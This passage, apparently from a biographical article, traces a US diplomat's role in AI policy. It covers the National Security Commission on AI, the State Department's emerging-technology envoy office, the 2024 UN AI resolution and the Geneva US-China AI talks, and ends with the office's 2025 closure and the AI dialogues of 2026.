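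VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Issues Report* quoted Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union, who wanted civil liberties protections in place before agencies deployed AI systems widely. The commission had called for stronger oversight, ways for people to seek redress, and a task force to study privacy and civil rights. Toomey's point about timing still holds, because a task force can easily finish its work after agencies have started using the systems.

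The commissioners' ties to industry are also an obvious concern. The members included technology executives such as Andrew Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, and the commission recommended that the government pay for shared cloud computing. Schmidt and Work worried that only "a few big companies" and powerful states would be able to make the biggest breakthroughs, and the research infrastructure was meant to widen access. But the big cloud companies would presumably sell much of it. The commission held about 15 hours of public meetings and released more than 700 pages of drafts for comment, which helps outsiders look for bias but does not remove a conflict of interest.

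### How the proposals fared

The commission had the most success with its recommendations on chips. Congress funded domestic chipmaking through the CHIPS and Science Act, and the Department of Commerce's *The Decisive Decade* (2024) describes an expanded system of export controls. The July 2020 memo had urged the government to put controls on hardware first, and to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking machines from China. These policies had many other supporters, so it is hard to know how much the report contributed.

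The United States and China held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The talks were a step toward the commission's proposal, although the commission had wanted a regular dialogue that included military officials. The 2025 deadline for AI readiness has passed, and it is unclear whether it was met. The executive summary listed what the Pentagon should build but set no threshold for success, so officials could plausibly report either progress or failure.

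### Policy Planning and the Special Competitive Studies Project

Center probably joined the Policy Planning Staff after the commission. His biography credits him with helping to develop the State Department's strategic framework for cyberspace and emerging technology, but gives no details of the framework's contents. If he did join after the commission, it was in 2021 or later, around the time of the review that Saeed described. He would then have been close to the decisions about who should run technology policy, though his part in them is unknown.

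He then became a senior advisor at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt founded to continue the commission's work. Its staff overlapped heavily with the commission's. SCSP's *Defense Panel Interim Panel Report* (2022) lists Schmidt as chair and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, as president, with Work and Schadlow on the board of advisors. The report does not list Center as a contributor.

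SCSP does not appear to have published anything under Center's name. Its first main report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (September 2022), was the collective work of the staff. The chapter closest to Center's experience, *Remaking U.S. Global Leadership in the Age of Technology Competition*, calls for a broad rethinking of the aims, tools and organization of American foreign policy. The chapter is unsigned, and its subject alone is not enough to attribute it to him. SCSP's *Foreign Policy Memo* (2025) still called for an overhaul of the foreign policy apparatus, two years after Center had left to set up the envoy's office.

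## AI diplomacy at the State Department

Secretary of State Antony Blinken introduced the idea of the envoy's office in the October 2021 speech in which he announced the cyber bureau. He wanted the United States to help set the standards for new technologies, working with democratic partners "tech by tech, issue by issue", as FedScoop reported. The office opened on 3 January 2023. The State Department's *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023) explains that the office was created because these technologies had become an integral part of foreign policy and the competition to develop them was intensifying. The office would bring in expertise, coordinate policy across the department and deal with foreign partners.

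The mission statement on the State Department's *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* web page, from early 2023, puts American "competitive advantages" first. It makes the office the department's focal point for strategic competition and for cooperation with allies and partners. The office opened about a month after ChatGPT's release, and the statement does not mention AI safety or talks with rivals, which became the best-known part of Center's job.

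### Deputy, then acting envoy

The department opened the office without naming an envoy and asked Center, as deputy, to build it. He reported to Deputy Secretary Wendy Sherman through Nathaniel Fick of the cyber bureau. However, the State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025), a notice of later reorganization plans, lists the office among those that reported directly to the secretary. Either the arrangement changed or the notice reflects the organization chart rather than daily practice.

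There was still no envoy in October 2023, according to *State Department Appoints Top S&T Adviser After Long Vacancy* (McKenzie, 2023). Center was still deputy at a public event in February 2024. When the White House announced the Geneva talks that May, it called him acting special envoy, so his title probably changed in between. The department appears never to have appointed a permanent envoy.

A biography on the Miller Center's *Regulating AI in a fragmented world* (2026) event page dates his service as acting envoy to 2023–2025, which probably merges the two titles. It also places his Policy Planning job before his time as an NSC director. His official biography suggests the opposite order, so the date of the Policy Planning job is less certain.

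### The case for a global conversation

Center gave the keynote at a George Washington University seminar on 31 May 2023. The event's full title linked science diplomacy to a new American "techno-industrial strategy", and the panel that followed included science counselors from the EU delegation and the Japanese embassy. Both fit the office's early emphasis on competition and allies. The Space Policy Institute's *Science and Technology Diplomacy* (2023) page has a recording but no transcript.

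At a February 2024 event hosted by Foreign Policy magazine, Center said that AI safety "truly needs to be a global conversation," according to Nextgov/FCW's *US has shared AI security interests with 'every country around the world'*. He said China had to be part of it because Chinese-backed companies were also developing powerful systems, and he argued that all countries had an interest in a shared framework for managing the risks.

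Center expected countries to write different laws because, he said, their governments held very different views on how to balance risk and opportunity. But he saw an emerging consensus "at least at the architectural level", by which he seems to have meant broad principles. American diplomacy had started from domestic policy, moved to the G7 group of rich democracies, and was now turning to the UN.

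Center also thought that the United States could compete with China while agreeing with it on risk. This is plausible for dangers that neither government wants, such as an accident with a powerful AI system. Agreement is harder when a safety rule would slow one side more than the other, or when one side mainly objects to the competition itself. Shared safety principles also offer a much vaguer reward than the German-Soviet bargain in "Tech-Politik", which gave each side something concrete.

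### The UN AI resolution

The United States circulated a draft resolution on AI at the UN in December 2023. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, was the public face of the effort. According to Axios' *Scoop*, she called the goal of winning over all 193 member states "crazily ambitious" and raised the matter directly with the Chinese ambassador. American diplomats chose the General Assembly over the Security Council to involve countries beyond the major powers, even though the Assembly, unlike the Council, generally cannot pass binding resolutions.

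The Assembly adopted the resolution on 21 March 2024 without a vote. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, describes it as the Assembly's first resolution on AI. The resolution's premise is that safe AI would speed up progress toward the UN's 2030 development goals, while badly designed or malicious AI would hold it back.

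Much of the resolution calls for funding, partnerships, technology transfer and better digital infrastructure, so that developing countries can share in the benefits of AI. The rest, on safety, calls on governments to develop their own rules for AI and support ways of finding and reducing risks before anyone deploys a system. It also calls on them to protect people from discrimination and respect human rights throughout a system's life. The resolution does not cover military AI.

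None of this is binding. The resolution creates no rules or institution, and it does not start work on a treaty. The Council of Europe adopted a binding agreement that May, so one was possible, at least among fewer states.

Supporters had a more modest aim. The White House said that nearly four months of negotiations had given the world a "baseline set of principles", and Vice President Kamala Harris called the resolution a step toward clear international norms. The resolution had some success by this standard. In July 2024, with US support, the Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

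But that follow-up was also about access, on which governments can agree relatively easily. The United States was meanwhile seeking signatures for its own non-binding declaration on the military use of AI, which had 54 backers, not including China. The UN resolution therefore probably won wide support because it left out military use, the hardest subject. When a government joins a consensus without having to give anything up, that is little evidence that it will change its behavior.

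Center's documented part in this was small. He discussed the planned resolution at the February event. Days before the Assembly acted, he also spoke at a State Department briefing for ambassadors and their deputies from 90 countries, according to CDT, a digital rights group whose chief executive was on a later panel. He appeared with Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, and Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the government's AI Safety Institute, and Blinken also spoke. Thomas-Greenfield and the US mission in New York handled the negotiation, though Center may well have done more in private, since his office was responsible for coordinating AI diplomacy.

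### The Geneva talks

Center had a much larger role in the US-China talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Center led the American delegation with Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Its members came from the White House and the State and Commerce departments.

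Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the ministries of science and of industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Yang's post suggests that Beijing saw the meeting as a matter of relations with Washington as well as a technical exchange. Neither government listed anyone from its defense ministry, so the meeting was not well suited to discussing the military dangers that had most worried the AI commission.

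The Americans wanted to compare how the two governments understood the risks of advanced AI and what they were doing about them. China had a broader agenda, which included having the UN lead on AI governance and getting the United States to loosen its limits on technology exports. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), the Chinese delegation also proposed joint research and development projects. That was an unlikely request because Washington was trying to keep advanced chips out of China.

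The two governments issued separate accounts and no joint statement. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. It also said that lines of communication should stay open. The Chinese foreign ministry, in a text that Geopolitechs translated, called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive. It reported a "stern stance" against American restrictions and pressure. (The version by CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), a state broadcaster's report, has "repression" in place of "pressure".)

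Each side published its own complaint and left out the other's, as Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in their Associated Press article, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. The only common ground in the Chinese account is that AI brings both opportunities and risks and that the two governments would carry out what their presidents had agreed. Geopolitechs called this "very limited consensus".

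Few observers had expected more. In *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Manoj Harjani thought the meeting mattered as a precedent because regular talks could reduce the risk of miscommunication. He proposed human control of nuclear weapons as a next topic. China-US Focus, which was more skeptical, predicted that the United States would keep its export controls and that neither side could verify the other's promises. It also doubted that a hotline for AI incidents would help, given how earlier crisis channels had performed. It expected more from unofficial meetings where experts could work through simulated crises.

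In hindsight, the evidence that Geneva set a precedent looks mixed. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, close to the statement the AI commission had wanted from China. But another State Department official had publicly urged China to make that commitment before Geneva, so it is hard to say whether the meeting helped. The two governments did not agree on a new round of AI talks until May 2026.

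### The end of the office

The envoy's office did not last long under the second Trump administration. In April 2025 Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations noticed that Secretary of State Marco Rubio's reorganization plan omitted it, and told Cybersecurity Dive that the plan would produce "fragmentation and turf battles" over technology. The department then told Congress that it would abolish the office and move its functions to the cyber bureau, under a new deputy assistant secretary for critical and emerging technologies.

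In theory, this merger was sensible and closer to the single lead that the AI commission had wanted. Merry Walker, a Foreign Service officer who had worked in the envoy's office, told FedScoop that she saw the logic of a reorganization because some of the work overlapped (*State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*).

On 11 July 2025 the State Department began laying off about 1,350 employees. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it fired all five civil servants in the envoy's office, while some Foreign Service officers remained with no clear future. A former official told Nextgov/FCW that the cyber bureau had expected to take on the office's staff, but that the office was now "largely eliminated" (*State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements*, 2025). The cyber bureau also lost staff.

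The department replied that many of the offices it was closing were outdated or duplicative. That is a fair reason to merge units but a poor reason to fire specialists whose work was supposed to continue. Walker pointed out that the administration had called AI a priority and would need people to carry out its policy abroad.

Some of the work went to the new Bureau of Emerging Threats. In *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, Schwartz and Wier (2025) welcomed the proposal as building on the Biden-era envoy. Both were former deputy assistant secretaries of state, Schwartz under Biden, and they criticized the staff cuts, so their support was not simply partisan. They thought the department would handle the security risks of new technology better by dealing with them alongside arms control. The bureau opened in March 2026 with five offices, including one for "disruptive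 technology", according to Security Today. It concentrates on adversaries, so it covers only part of the work of the envoy's office, which had also sought support for shared principles from 90 countries' diplomats.

### Policy after the envoy

American policy at the UN also changed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI. This was technically consistent with the 2024 resolution, which had left regulation to national governments. But the Biden administration had gone to the UN to build a worldwide consensus, while the Trump administration treated the UN's ambitions mainly as a threat.

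Talks with China fared better. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) links growing concern in Washington and Beijing to the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, released in April, to carry out cyberattacks.

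Chow also quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, who argued that Americans should keep talking in order to learn what China was doing and where it was vulnerable. Unlike Center's 2024 argument, hers does not depend on the two countries agreeing on anything, but China can learn about the United States in the same way.

In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The incident channel goes beyond anything the two sides announced in Geneva, but China-US Focus's doubts about hotlines also apply to it.

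Center had left the government by then. The Miller Center says his service ended in 2025 but gives no month, so he may have left with the Biden administration or later. By March 2026 he was a senior fellow at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies.

That month he joined a panel at the University of Virginia, covered in The Cavalier Daily's *Miller Center panelists discuss growth of AI* (2026). The moderator asked whether the Biden administration's approach, which had started from voluntary promises by companies, could go any further. Center did not quite answer the question, replying that companies often police themselves early in a technology's development. He was more direct about Europe, which he thought had regulated heavily and then felt "buyer's remorse" as the technology developed.

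He also said he had been surprised by how many countries accepted the basic American framework of transparency, AI for the good of society and information sharing between governments. He saw "a fairly clear path" to a governance framework built on such principles. He took much the same position in 2024, and the UN resolution gives it some support. But he had helped to promote that framework, and countries can agree on principles without settling who would enforce them. The path also looked less clear after the US government rejected global governance of AI and closed the office that had promoted shared principles.

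He was less hopeful about the September summit. An NPR interview that week, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon, 2026), introduced him as a former negotiator with China who had doubts about it.
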